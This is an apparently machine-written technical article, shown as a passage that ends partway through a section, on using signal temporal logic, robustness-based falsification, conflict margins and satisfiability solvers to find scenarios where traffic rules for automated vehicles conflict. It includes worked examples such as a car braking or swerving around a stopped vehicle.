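# Searching for driving scenarios in which temporal-logic traffic rules conflict

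## Background: rules as formulas, robustness and falsification

Automated vehicles have to obey traffic rules, which engineers often write as formulas of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. A formula leaves little doubt about what counts as a breach, and a program can check it against thousands of simulated drives. But two reasonable rules can be impossible to obey together in some situations. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a scooter rider fell from the bike lane onto the road in front of a Waymo car. The car could not both avoid the rider and hold its lane, so it swerved left, nearly into the opposing lane. Engineers can search for such conflicts in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen on the road, varying the starting speeds, the gaps between vehicles and the behaviour of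 other road users until two rules clash.

The search for rule conflicts uses most of the same techniques as falsification, an established testing method in which an optimiser looks for a simulated run that violates a formula. In falsification, the car under test, or ego vehicle, is controlled by one particular planner, the software that chooses its manoeuvres, so a violation shows only that this planner broke a rule. Showing that two rules conflict requires showing that every manoeuvre open to the ego vehicle would have broken at least one of them. Both methods express the rules in the same language and score a drive in the same way.

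### Two traffic rules in signal temporal logic

Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 as a language for describing signals, which are real-valued quantities that vary over time, such as the ego vehicle's speed v or its distance d to the nearest pedestrian. The smallest formulas are predicates, inequalities that are true or false at a single moment, such as v < 50 with speed in km/h. Larger formulas combine predicates using "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators, each with a time window in seconds.

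A speed limit needs only the operator "always". Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a survey of the field, write it in this form, where T is the length of the drive:

always[0, T] (v < 50)

A rule about pedestrians needs "eventually" as well. Suppose that whenever a pedestrian is closer than 25 metres, the car has two seconds to get below 30 km/h:

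always[0, T] (if d < 25 then eventually[0, 2] (v < 30))

The inner window is relative to the moment being checked, so [0, 2] means the two seconds after that moment. "If A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B", so the rule holds trivially while nobody is near. The rule is surely laxer than the drafter meant, because a car can satisfy it by dipping to 29 km/h once every two seconds and driving at 35 km/h in between. Chang and colleagues include a similar but more careful rule in their benchmark. It applies when the ego vehicle is on course to come within a minimum distance of a pedestrian or cyclist and is approaching faster than a threshold, and it requires sufficient deceleration instead of a particular speed.

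The remaining operator is "until". "A until B" is true when B becomes true at some point within the window and A holds up to that point. Mehdipour and colleagues use it for the rule that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the sidewalk. With a window of [0, 5], the same operator can express the rule that the car must slow down and come to a complete stop within five seconds.

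STL needs only one temporal operator, "until". *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a grammar with five cases: the constant "true", a predicate, "not", "and", and "until" with a time window. "Eventually A" can then be written as "true until A", and "always A" as "not eventually not A".

Older temporal logics share these operators. Linear temporal logic captures only the order of events, and metric temporal logic adds clock time. STL adds predicates over real-valued quantities, which suits rules about speeds and distances. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL is the preferred logic for rules of the road. One of the main advantages they list is that it can measure how well a drive satisfies a rule, as well as whether it does.

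### Robustness

The grade is called robustness. It is positive when a drive satisfies the formula and negative when the drive violates it, and its size measures by how much. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, motivate the idea with two signals and a rule with the same form as the pedestrian rule: if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, so a true-or-false check gives them the same result, but one satisfies it only barely and fails when a little noise is added.

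The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards through the formula:

- A predicate gives its margin. For v < 50 that is 50 − v.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its window, and "eventually" the largest.
- For "A until B", consider each moment in the window at which B might come true. Take the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's worst value up to then, and keep the best result over all such moments.

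For example, the ego vehicle approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb 70 metres ahead, and the simulator records speed (km/h) and distance (m) once a second for six seconds. The "always" in the pedestrian rule covers only the first four seconds, because each check also requires data from the following two seconds.

| Time (s) | v | d | 50 − v | d − 25 | 30 − v | Largest 30 − v from now to 2 s later | Larger of that and d − 25 |
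|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 70 | 6 | 45 | −14 | −14 | 45 |
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 2 | 32 | −18 | −10 | 32 |
| 2 | 47 | 44 | 3 | 19 | −17 | −3 | 19 |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 7 | −10 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 33 | 22 | 17 | −3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 28 | 13 | 22 | −12 | 2 | | |
| 6 | 26 | 6 | 24 | −19 | 4 | | |

The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest entry in its column. For the speed limit, that column is 50 − v, and the car peaks at 48 km/h after one second, so the robustness is +2. For the pedestrian rule, the smallest entry in the last column is +4, at the fourth second. The pedestrian is already within 25 metres then and the car is still doing 33 km/h, but two seconds later it has slowed to 26 km/h, and 30 − 26 = 4. The robustness of both rules together is the smaller of the two values, +2. If the car had braked less and had still been doing 32 and 31 km/h at the last two readings,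 the entry for the fourth second would have been −1, and so would the robustness of the pedestrian rule.

The last column mixes units. The 7 in the third second is in metres and the 4 below it is in km/h, but the minimum compares them as plain numbers. This does no harm here, but *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) gives an example where it does. The example combines limits on engine speed and road speed with a requirement to reach third gear. Early in a search, the engine-speed term can be thousands below zero, the road-speed term tens below and the gear term −1 or −2, so the minimum equals the engine-speed term and hides any progress on the other two.

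If a signal has robustness 2, every signal that stays within 2 of it at all times gets the same verdict. Fainekos and Pappas proved this guarantee for any nonzero robustness, provided that each predicate's margin is a true distance to the boundary of the set it describes. A value of exactly zero doesn't determine the verdict, since the signal may lie on either side of the boundary. The computed value can also understate the real margin. Take a signal that stays at 0, and a rule that at every moment it must lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule. The recursion gives only 1, because each range alone leaves a margin of 1 and "or" takes the larger of the two margins. The value is exact for a satisfied formula made only of "and" and "always", so the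 +2 for the speed limit is exact. The pedestrian rule contains an "or" and an "eventually", so its +4 may be lower than the real margin.

With only one reading a second, the car could have reached 51 km/h between two rows of the table. Fainekos and Pappas worked out conditions under which the result of a check on samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must not be able to change by more than the margin the check found between two samples.

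### Falsification as minimisation

With a number in hand, looking for a violation becomes an optimisation problem. Write M for the simulated system, x₀ for its initial state and u for the input signal that drives it. Together they produce a trajectory M(x₀, u). For a rule φ with robustness ρ, the task is to

minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u), 0) over all permitted x₀ and u,

where the 0 means that the evaluation starts at time zero. A negative value is a counterexample. In a driving simulator, x₀ and u come down to the scenario parameters, the numbers that fix one run: starting speeds, gaps, and the settings that govern how the other road users behave.

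An input signal is a curve, and no optimiser can search over all curves, so the usual approach is to define the curve by its values at a few control points and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic gearbox and a rule that its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake turn the problem into a search over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the rule no longer applies. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2, so it is a counterexample to the rule.

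Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the loop that performs such a search. A sampler picks an initial state and the numbers that define the input. The simulator runs the system from that state with that input and outputs a trajectory. A monitor computes the trajectory's robustness, which the sampler uses to choose the next sample. The loop ends when the robustness falls below zero or the budget runs out. Abbas and colleagues assume the system is deterministic, so the same choice always produces the same trajectory. In a traffic simulator with randomly behaving pedestrians, this requires fixing the random seed or making it one of the parameters the sampler picks.

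Their own sampler moves from the current input to a new candidate whenever the candidate's robustness is no higher. If the robustness is higher by Δ, the sampler still moves with probability e^(−βΔ), where β controls how strict the search is. With β = 1, it accepts a candidate whose robustness is higher by 1 about 37% of the time. Accepting some worse candidates lets the search leave regions where every small change raises robustness although lower values exist elsewhere. In the long run, the sampler visits inputs with low robustness exponentially more often than inputs with high robustness.

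A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the rule always holds. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a proof by sampling could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs, and that further sampling only adds confidence. A failed search can still be useful, because the run with the lowest robustness shows where the system came closest to a violation, which designers often want to see.

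### Why the search works without gradients

Many optimisers follow the slope of a function downhill, which suits robustness poorly because it consists of nested minima and maxima. In the table above, the robustness of the speed limit depends only on the speed at one second, so small changes to the other speeds do not affect it. If the speed at two seconds rises from 47 to above 48, robustness depends on that speed instead, and the function has a kink at the switch. Such functions have many flat stretches and corners, and usually several separate low points.

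The simulated system adds further difficulties. Because a gearbox shifts and a planner chooses between braking and overtaking, a tiny change in the starting gap can lead to a different manoeuvre and make the robustness jump. Abbas and colleagues note that a simulation gives the robustness for any input, but that the function cannot be written in closed form and that obtaining its gradients directly is infeasible in all but the simplest cases. The usual solution is to treat the system as a black box, which Corso and colleagues define as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The search then only needs to feed in an input and observe the output. This is a large part of the method's appeal for driving, where the planner may be a neural network or another company's software. Smooth approximations of robustness exist, but gradient-based optimisation with them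 also needs some access to the system's internals.

### Where the approach came from

Sato and colleagues trace optimisation-based falsification to Fainekos and Pappas, who worked with metric temporal logic, and the same recursion works for STL. In 2011, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented *S-TaLiRo*, a public Matlab toolbox that runs the falsification loop on models in Simulink, Matlab's simulation environment and a standard in the car industry. They demonstrated it on a heating system for ten rooms, with starting temperatures between 17 and 18 degrees and a rule that no room may fall below its own minimum. The toolbox found a violation with robustness −0.429.

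According to Annapureddy and colleagues, Breach was the only other public toolbox at the time that could compute robustness for real-valued signals, and it could not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models. Verimag, the French laboratory that hosts Breach's page, now lists falsifying STL requirements with various optimisers among Breach's uses. The loop has hardly changed since, and most later work replaces one of its parts. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the sampler with a large language model, which needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications.

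### Rulebooks

Robustness measures how far a drive is from breaking a rule, but it doesn't determine which rule should give way when a car cannot keep them all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a structure for this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. They define a rule as any function that assigns an outcome a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and larger for worse violations. A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

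Much of their work concerns how to score a car that has to break the rule. A speed limit of 45 km/h could score 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, but then a car that cannot comply would score the same for a small breach as for a large one. They prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

Chang and colleagues also score violations as positive numbers, whereas a violation has negative robustness. Flipping the sign of the robustness and replacing any negative result with zero gives a rulebook score, but a car that stayed 20 km/h under the speed limit then gets the same score as one that barely stayed under it. This hardly matters for judging a finished drive, but a search that has not yet found a violation needs the lost information about how close each drive came to one.

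This example, adapted from Censi and colleagues with one rule left out, shows how the priority order works. An obstacle stands in the ego vehicle's lane, and there are three rules: do not get stuck behind the obstacle, stay in the lane, and keep a minimum clearance from obstacles. The first outranks the other two, which are not ranked against each other. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or swing wide across the lane boundary. Stopping is the worst choice because only stopping breaks the top rule. The rulebook does not rank the other two manoeuvres, since squeezing past breaks the clearance rule and swinging wide breaks the lane rule. Censi and colleagues see this gap as a merit because developers can settle details that the specification has no reason to fix. If the developers later rank lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past.

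## What counts as a conflict between two rules

Suppose a simulator log shows the ego vehicle crossing the lane boundary to get around a stopped car. It kept its clearance rule and broke its lane rule, but the log doesn't show whether it could have kept both. If the two formulas contradict each other, no drive could ever satisfy both, and the engineers should rewrite the rules. If the formulas are compatible but the car was going too fast to stop in the space it had, they should decide which rule gives way. If the car had plenty of space to stop and the planner swerved anyway, they should repair the planner.

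### Contradiction, forced conflict and planner trade-off

Call the rules A and B. Write θ for the scenario parameters and T(θ) for the set of all trajectories that the ego vehicle could physically drive in that scenario. The rules are contradictory if

for every signal s: s violates A or s violates B.

This covers every conceivable signal, including ones that no car could produce, so it depends on the formulas alone. A forced conflict belongs to a particular scenario θ and has two conditions:

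for every trajectory τ in T(θ): τ violates A or τ violates B; and

some trajectory in T(θ) satisfies A, and some trajectory in T(θ) satisfies B.

The second condition excludes scenarios in which the vehicle could not satisfy one of the rules even if it ignored the other. For example, if a pedestrian steps out half a metre in front of the bumper, no manoeuvre satisfies the clearance rule. Without the second condition, the clearance rule would count as conflicting with every other rule in that scenario.

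A planner trade-off concerns one planner π, which drives a single trajectory τ_π in scenario θ:

τ_π satisfies one of the two rules and violates the other.

This definition does not cover every possible run, so a trade-off is only weak evidence of a forced conflict. In a forced conflict, any planner that keeps one rule produces a trade-off, but so can a planner that failed to find a better manoeuvre. A single run that keeps both rules shows that its scenario has no forced conflict, but failed runs cannot prove that there is one, however many there are.

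The closest published definition comes from work on drones. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) says that two STL requirements conflict when, given the flight so far, no possible future signal satisfies both. A model of the environment, which maps each state and action to the next state, limits the futures to ones the drone can fly. In one of the paper's examples, a surveillance drone must stay more than 10 metres from a pursuing drone and must also move away from the edge of its permitted area whenever it comes within 20 metres of that edge. The definition does not require that each rule be achievable alone. The paper's working system also uses a cruder test that flags any two features whose commands affect the same part of the environment. This test would flag two features that both steer the drone even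 when one course satisfies both.

T(θ) includes trajectories that only a driver who knew the future would choose. If a child is about to run out from behind a van, a car that knew this could slow down in advance, so the scenario is not a forced conflict, even though no real planner could have known. A forced conflict is therefore a strong finding, because even a driver with perfect foresight from the start of the scenario could not have avoided it. Whether a conflict is forced also depends on when the scenario starts, and most forced conflicts would disappear if it began ten seconds earlier.

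### The conflict margin

Robustness turns the definition into a number. The conflict margin of a scenario is

m(θ) = max over τ in T(θ) of min(ρ_A(τ), ρ_B(τ)),

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the robustness values of the two rules. The inner minimum scores a trajectory by whichever rule it does worse on, and the maximum picks the trajectory with the best such score. If m(θ) is positive, some trajectory keeps both rules. If it is negative, every trajectory breaks at least one, and the scenario is a forced conflict provided that each rule can be kept alone. Zero leaves the matter undecided, as it does for a single formula.

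The planner's run τ_π is one of the trajectories in T(θ), so its score is a lower bound on the maximum. If the planner scores −2 and another trajectory scores +1, the planner broke a rule needlessly. Multiplying either robustness by a positive constant, for instance to change its units, can change the size of the margin but not its sign. Computing the maximum for a real vehicle is a separate problem, but simple cases need only school-level mechanics.

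### A stopped car at 25 m/s

The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. A car has stopped ahead, also in the middle of the lane. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide. A barrier beside the road leaves the ego vehicle exactly 2.8 metres of room to move sideways. Rule A requires the ego vehicle to stay at least 1 metre from the stopped car, and rule B requires it to stay in the lane.

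The ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that it responds at once, stays parallel to the road, and either brakes in a straight line or steers at constant speed, never both.

Within the lane, the vehicle can shift only 0.85 metres to either side, which is far too little to get past, so it can obey both rules only by stopping. Braking from 25 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 25² / (2 × 6) = 52.1 metres. With the 1-metre clearance, the gap must be at least 53.1 metres.

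To pass the stopped car, the moving car must shift sideways by half of each car's width plus the clearance, which is 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8 metres. Because of the barrier, it must have no sideways speed at the end of the shift. The quickest way is to accelerate sideways for half the time and decelerate for the other half. Each half covers 1.4 metres, and 1.4 = ½ × 4 × t² gives t = 0.84 seconds. The whole shift takes 1.67 seconds, during which the car travels 41.8 metres forward.

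If the gap is above 53.1 metres, the car can stop in its lane and there is no conflict. Between 41.8 and 53.1 metres, it can keep rule A by swerving or rule B by driving straight on, but not both, so the conflict is unavoidable. Below 41.8 metres, it can still keep rule B by staying in its lane and hitting the stopped car, but it cannot keep rule A whatever it does, so this no longer counts as a conflict between two rules.

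The conflict margin follows from the same sums. Let ρ_A be the smallest distance between the cars, minus 1 metre. Let ρ_B be the smallest distance from the ego vehicle's side to the lane boundary, which is negative when that side is over the line. Both are in metres.

| Gap (m) | Trajectory with the best score | ρ_A | ρ_B | Conflict margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Brake and stop 7.9 m short | 6.92 | 0.85 | +0.85 | No conflict |
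| 53.5 | Brake and stop 1.42 m short | 0.42 | 0.85 | +0.42 | No conflict |
| 52.5 | Brake and stop 0.42 m short | −0.58 | 0.85 | −0.58 | Forced conflict |
| 48 | Swerve 1.825 m and pass 2.5 cm away | −0.975 | −0.975 | −0.975 | Forced conflict |
| 35 | Swerve 1.825 m and pass 2.5 cm away | −0.975 | −0.975 | −0.975 | Rule A impossible |

The margin is the same at 48 and at 35 metres, although only the 48-metre scenario is a forced conflict. The definition therefore needs a separate check that each rule is achievable alone.

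The size of a negative margin is also a poor measure of harm. The best-scoring trajectory at 48 metres breaks both rules by the same amount and passes the stopped car with 2.5 centimetres to spare. Driving straight into the car scores −1, which is hardly worse, because the distance between two cars cannot fall below zero however hard they collide. Chu and colleagues faced a related problem when they loosened conflicting rules automatically, and they let the user limit how much each rule could be loosened. Their pursued drone could come closer than 10 metres to the other drone but never closer than 2 metres.

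The same numbers separate a forced conflict from a planner trade-off. A planner that swerves around the stopped car from 48 metres away could not have kept both rules. If it makes the same swerve from 60 metres away, it breaks rule B unnecessarily, because it could have braked and stopped almost 8 metres short. In both logs, the car keeps its clearance and crosses the lane boundary.

Crash researchers have names for the two limits. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the "time to brake" and the "time to steer" as the latest moments at which braking or steering still avoids a collision. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes earlier work by Shiller and Sundar on the "last point" for steering, the shortest distance at which a car at a given speed can still steer clear of an obstacle. With rule A's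 extra metre included, the forced conflict begins when the time to brake runs out and ends at the last point for steering. A car at 25 m/s covers the 11.3 metres between them in 0.45 seconds. A search that samples starting gaps anywhere between 0 and 200 metres would pick one in that range about once in 18 tries.

### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The ban on braking while steering affects only the lower limit, because steering within the lane does not help. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) notes that combining braking and steering could further reduce the probability of a collision. If the car could brake at the full 6 m/s² throughout the sidestep, it would need a gap of 33.4 metres instead of 41.8. But real tyres share their grip between braking and steering. With an elliptical trade-off between the braking and steering limits,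 the best steady combination is to brake at about 2.5 m/s² while steering, which reduces the required gap only to about 40 metres.

The barrier matters more. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) calculates the sideways acceleration needed to avoid an object without requiring the car to end up driving straight. By its formula, moving the 2.8 metres sideways takes 1.18 seconds, or 29.6 metres of road. The car would then pass the obstacle moving sideways at 4.7 m/s and need another 2.8 metres of width to straighten out. On a wide empty road that may be acceptable, and the forced conflict would stretch from about 30 to 53 metres.

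A response delay increases both limits by the same distance. Kaul and colleagues assume a delay of 0.3 seconds between sensor and actuator, which adds 7.5 metres to each limit at this speed. Whether to include the delay depends on what "possible" means. T(θ) should account for a delay in the brake hydraulics, which limits every planner, but not for one particular planner's computation time.

Better grip can remove the conflict. Kaul and colleagues cap braking at 10 m/s² and sideways acceleration at 5 m/s². With those limits and the barrier in place, the car can stop 1 metre short from 32.3 metres away, but the sidestep needs 37.4 metres. The car can therefore stop from any gap that leaves room to swerve, so rules A and B never conflict in this scenario. Slowing down has a similar effect, because with the original limits, stopping takes less road than the sidestep at all ordinary speeds below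 about 19.5 m/s (70 km/h). This fits the general pattern in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), where braking is the more feasible way to avoid a collision at low speed and steering at high speed.

Whether a conflict is forced therefore depends on the two rules, the scenario and the model of the vehicle. If the modeled car can't brake as hard as the real one, the search will report conflicts that the real car could avoid.

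### Checking the formulas before any simulation

If two rules contradict each other, every scenario violates at least one of them, so there is no point in searching a simulator for conflicts. A solver can find the contradiction from the formulas alone. *STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of STL formulas as consistent if at least one signal satisfies all of them, so checking consistency is a satisfiability problem.

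Contradictions can be hard to spot by eye. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, give an example from a railroad system with two requirements on an angle a:

always[3, 50] (eventually[5, 20] (a ≥ 80))

always[10, 60] (if a ≥ 80 then always[20, 40] (a < 60))

Time runs in whole steps. The first requirement forces a to reach 80 at some step s from 10 to 25. The second requirement then keeps a below 60 from step s + 20 to step s + 40. But the first requirement also forces a to be at least 80 at some step between s + 20 and s + 35, so no signal satisfies both.

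The solver builds a tableau, a tree of the possible ways to satisfy the formulas. Suppose it is given two simpler rules, always[0, 4] (v < 30) and eventually[0, 4] (v > 50). The first rule requires v < 30 at every step from 0 to 4. The second can be met at any of those steps, so at step 0 the tree splits into a "now" branch and a "later" branch. The solver rejects the "now" branch because v would have to be both below 30 and above 50. The "later" branch moves on to step 1, where the same split occurs. At step 4 the second rule can no longer be postponed, so the last branch fails too. When every branch fails, the formulas are contradictory. If a branch reaches the end without a clash, the constraints along it describe a signal that satisfies all the rules.

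Checking a long time window step by step is slow, so the 2025 solver jumps over stretches where no change is expected. Zamponi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that solver, later found that the jumps could skip a clash. In their example, x must be negative from step 3 to step 5. For every step from 0 to 5, x must also be non-negative either at that step or two steps later. Since x is negative at step 3, it must be non-negative at step 5, which contradicts the first requirement. The 2025 solver jumped from step 3 to step 5, moved the obligation from step 5 to step 7 and wrongly accepted the formula as satisfiable. With traffic rules, this kind of error would make a contradictory pair appear consistent. Their new solver, STLSat, jumps only when no clash can occur in the skipped steps. They proved the new jump condition correct and formalised the proof in the proof assistant Lean with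 the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

With a large rule set, engineers also need to know which rules clash. STLSat labels each predicate with the rule it came from. Whenever a branch fails, the arithmetic solver returns the predicates that could not hold together. STLSat collects these from all failed branches and reports the rules they belong to, which form an unsatisfiable core. In one test, the water flow in an irrigation system had to reach 50 litres a minute regularly, drop below 5 soon after each time and stay there for a while, and never reach 100. STLSat found these three requirements inconsistent in well under a second and returned the first two as the core. A core may include rules irrelevant to the contradiction, because the method pools the clashes from all branches. Engineers can trim it by removing one rule at a time and checking again.

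STLSat can run two other engines alongside the tableau. One creates a separate variable for every signal at every step and passes the result to an arithmetic solver. The other translates the formulas into first-order logic, with signals as functions of time. Zamponi and colleagues measured these solving times in seconds, with a limit of 120:

| Requirement set | Rules | Verdict | 2025 tableau | STLSat tableau | STLSat, variable per step | STLSat, first-order logic |
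|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | Consistent | 0.53 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Railroad | 4 | Inconsistent | 5.41 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Irrigation | 3 | Inconsistent | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Over 120 |
| Aerospace | 31 | Consistent | 8.78 | Over 120 | 37.6 | Over 120 |
| Satellite control | 37 | Inconsistent | 3.12 | Over 120 | Over 120 | 0.02 |

No engine performs best on every set, so it makes sense to run all three at once. Only the tableau produces cores, however, and it timed out on the two largest sets. For the satellite rules, STLSat finds in 0.02 seconds that the 37 requirements are inconsistent but cannot identify which ones conflict. On two collections of 2,000 random STL formulas, at least one engine solved 1,429 and 1,272 respectively. Some failures are unavoidable because, as Melani and colleagues showed, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory required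 can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For a few dozen traffic rules with windows of several seconds, the check is still fast enough to run after every edit. It is also worth running because three of the requirement sets that Melani and colleagues tested were inconsistent.

A solver may report that rules are inconsistent because of a mistake in translating them into logic, rather than a conflict between the rules themselves. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a tool that uses small language models to translate English requirements into temporal logic. In one test the requirements were that every request must be granted, that requests will not be granted, and that some request will be made. These are inconsistent, but in some runs the tool mistranslated the second as "there are never any requests", so the solver reported a contradiction for the wrong reason. *Towards a Digital Highway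 Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop at a red light and another that lets them turn right on red if there is space. The second rule permits what the first forbids, but it does not require anyone to turn, so a car that waits complies with both. The formulas contradict each other only if the drafter writes the permission as a duty.

A verdict of "consistent" establishes much less. STLSat's predicates compare signal values at a single time step, and nothing connects the speed at one step to the speed at the next or to the distance covered. Given rules A and B for the stopped car, with a starting speed of 25 m/s and a gap of 48 metres, a solver can return a signal in which the car is doing 25 m/s at one step and is stationary at the next. Engineers could add some physics as extra formulas, such as "whenever v ≥ 20, one second later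 v ≥ 14" for brakes limited to 6 m/s². But they would need one formula for every speed level and, to track the gap, one for every combination of speed and distance, so the result would be large and coarse. A method that has a model of the vehicle is better suited to finding conflicts that arise from the dynamics.

### Boundary conditions in requirements engineering

The satisfiability check misses some conflicts for a reason unrelated to physics. Suppose the rule that the car must slow below 30 km/h near pedestrians is combined with a rule that it must stay above 40 km/h whenever a vehicle is following closer than 10 metres. A solver will find these rules consistent because an empty road satisfies both. They conflict only when the car is near a pedestrian and a vehicle is following that closely.

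Software engineers have studied this pattern since the 1990s. The standard reference is van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*. In this literature, goals that are consistent in general but clash under particular circumstances "diverge", and a formula that describes the circumstances is a boundary condition. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, state three requirements for one:

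- The boundary condition, the goals and the facts about the domain, such as natural laws, cannot all hold together.
- If any one goal is dropped, the rest can hold.
- The boundary condition is not simply the negation of the goals.

One example is a controller for a pump in a mine. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. Both goals can be satisfied in a mine with neither problem, but they conflict when high water and methane occur together, which is the boundary condition.

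The definition of a forced conflict has the same structure. In the stopped-car example, the limits on braking and steering are the facts about the domain, and "25 m/s with a gap between 42 and 53 metres" is the boundary condition. For two rules, the requirement about dropping a goal means that each rule can be satisfied on its own. But these methods use linear temporal logic, whose propositions are either true or false, so they cannot directly express a gap of 48 metres. A boundary condition also describes a whole class of situations in one formula, while a simulator search finds them one at a time.

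The idea also improves the check before simulation. Engineers can add a formula that requires both triggers to occur together, here a pedestrian within 25 metres and a vehicle following within 10 metres for the next two seconds, and run the solver again. It will then report a contradiction. The solver cannot determine whether such a situation is likely or serious. *ACoRe* (2023), which automates the resolution of such conflicts, treats this assessment as a separate stage between identifying a conflict and resolving it.

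Programs can also generate boundary conditions, but many of the results are useless. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method more than 1,000 times faster than the previous best, but most of its output, like that of earlier methods, did not help with debugging. For the mine pump, one valid boundary condition is "either the water is high now and the pump is off at the next step, or at some point there is methane and the pump is on at the next step". Each half only describes the controller breaking one goal. The formula still passes all three tests, because the first half is compatible with the methane goal and the second half with the water goal. Xia and colleagues therefore developed a second method, which merges a run that breaks one goal with a run that breaks the other, so that both triggers appear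 in the same run. This produces the informative condition that the water is high and there is methane.

A search over driving scenarios avoids such empty answers if the scenario parameters set only the starting conditions and the behaviour of other road users. The search then cannot return "the ego vehicle failed to brake" as a scenario.

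## Writing the rules and the scenario to be searched

A conflict search takes as input the traffic rules, written as formulas, and a scenario with some parameters left open. Errors in either input can produce conflicts that do not exist on the road. A formula that omits a legal exception may conflict with another rule even though the laws themselves do not conflict, and poorly chosen parameter ranges can put the ego vehicle in positions that no driver would reach.

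### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) write in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to judge cases on incomplete evidence. To formalise rules for German motorways, they gathered statutes, court decisions and legal advice, then restated each rule in precise natural language that lawyers could check. Next they defined the predicates that the restatement needed, such as "in the same lane", and combined them into a formula.

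One of the rules requires the ego vehicle to keep enough distance to avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. The formula compares the gap with

d_safe = v² / (2 × 10) − u² / (2 × 10.5) + 0.3v,

where v is the ego vehicle's speed and u the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in m/s. The 10 and 10.5 are the hardest braking that the two vehicles can manage, in m/s², and 0.3 seconds is the ego vehicle's reaction time. If both drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 11.1 metres.

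That is very short by human standards. A German rule of thumb, cited in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), is to keep a distance in metres of half the speedometer reading, which gives 54 metres. With equal brakes and a one-second reaction time, the formula would give 30 metres. A search would find different conflicts with each value, so the drafter should record the source of every threshold. Even a speed limit involves a choice. Manas and colleagues describe one project that allowed a 5% tolerance to match real enforcement, which turns v < 50 into v < 52.5.

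Recorded traffic can help check the thresholds. Maierhofer and colleagues ran eight of their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles and found that 63% kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed rule and 37% obeyed all eight rules. A low figure can mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is too strict. Here the drivers are probably at fault, since requiring 11 metres at 108 km/h is hardly strict. Every vehicle obeyed three of the rules, but this doesn't support their thresholds, because the recordings contained no emergency lanes, stopping or reversing.

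### Writing in the exceptions

The safe-distance rule has an exception for vehicles that cut in. The ego vehicle then has three seconds to recover the distance:

always (if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and not once[0, 3] (it began to cut in) then gap > d_safe)

The operator "once" is the mirror image of "eventually" and looks back over the past three seconds.

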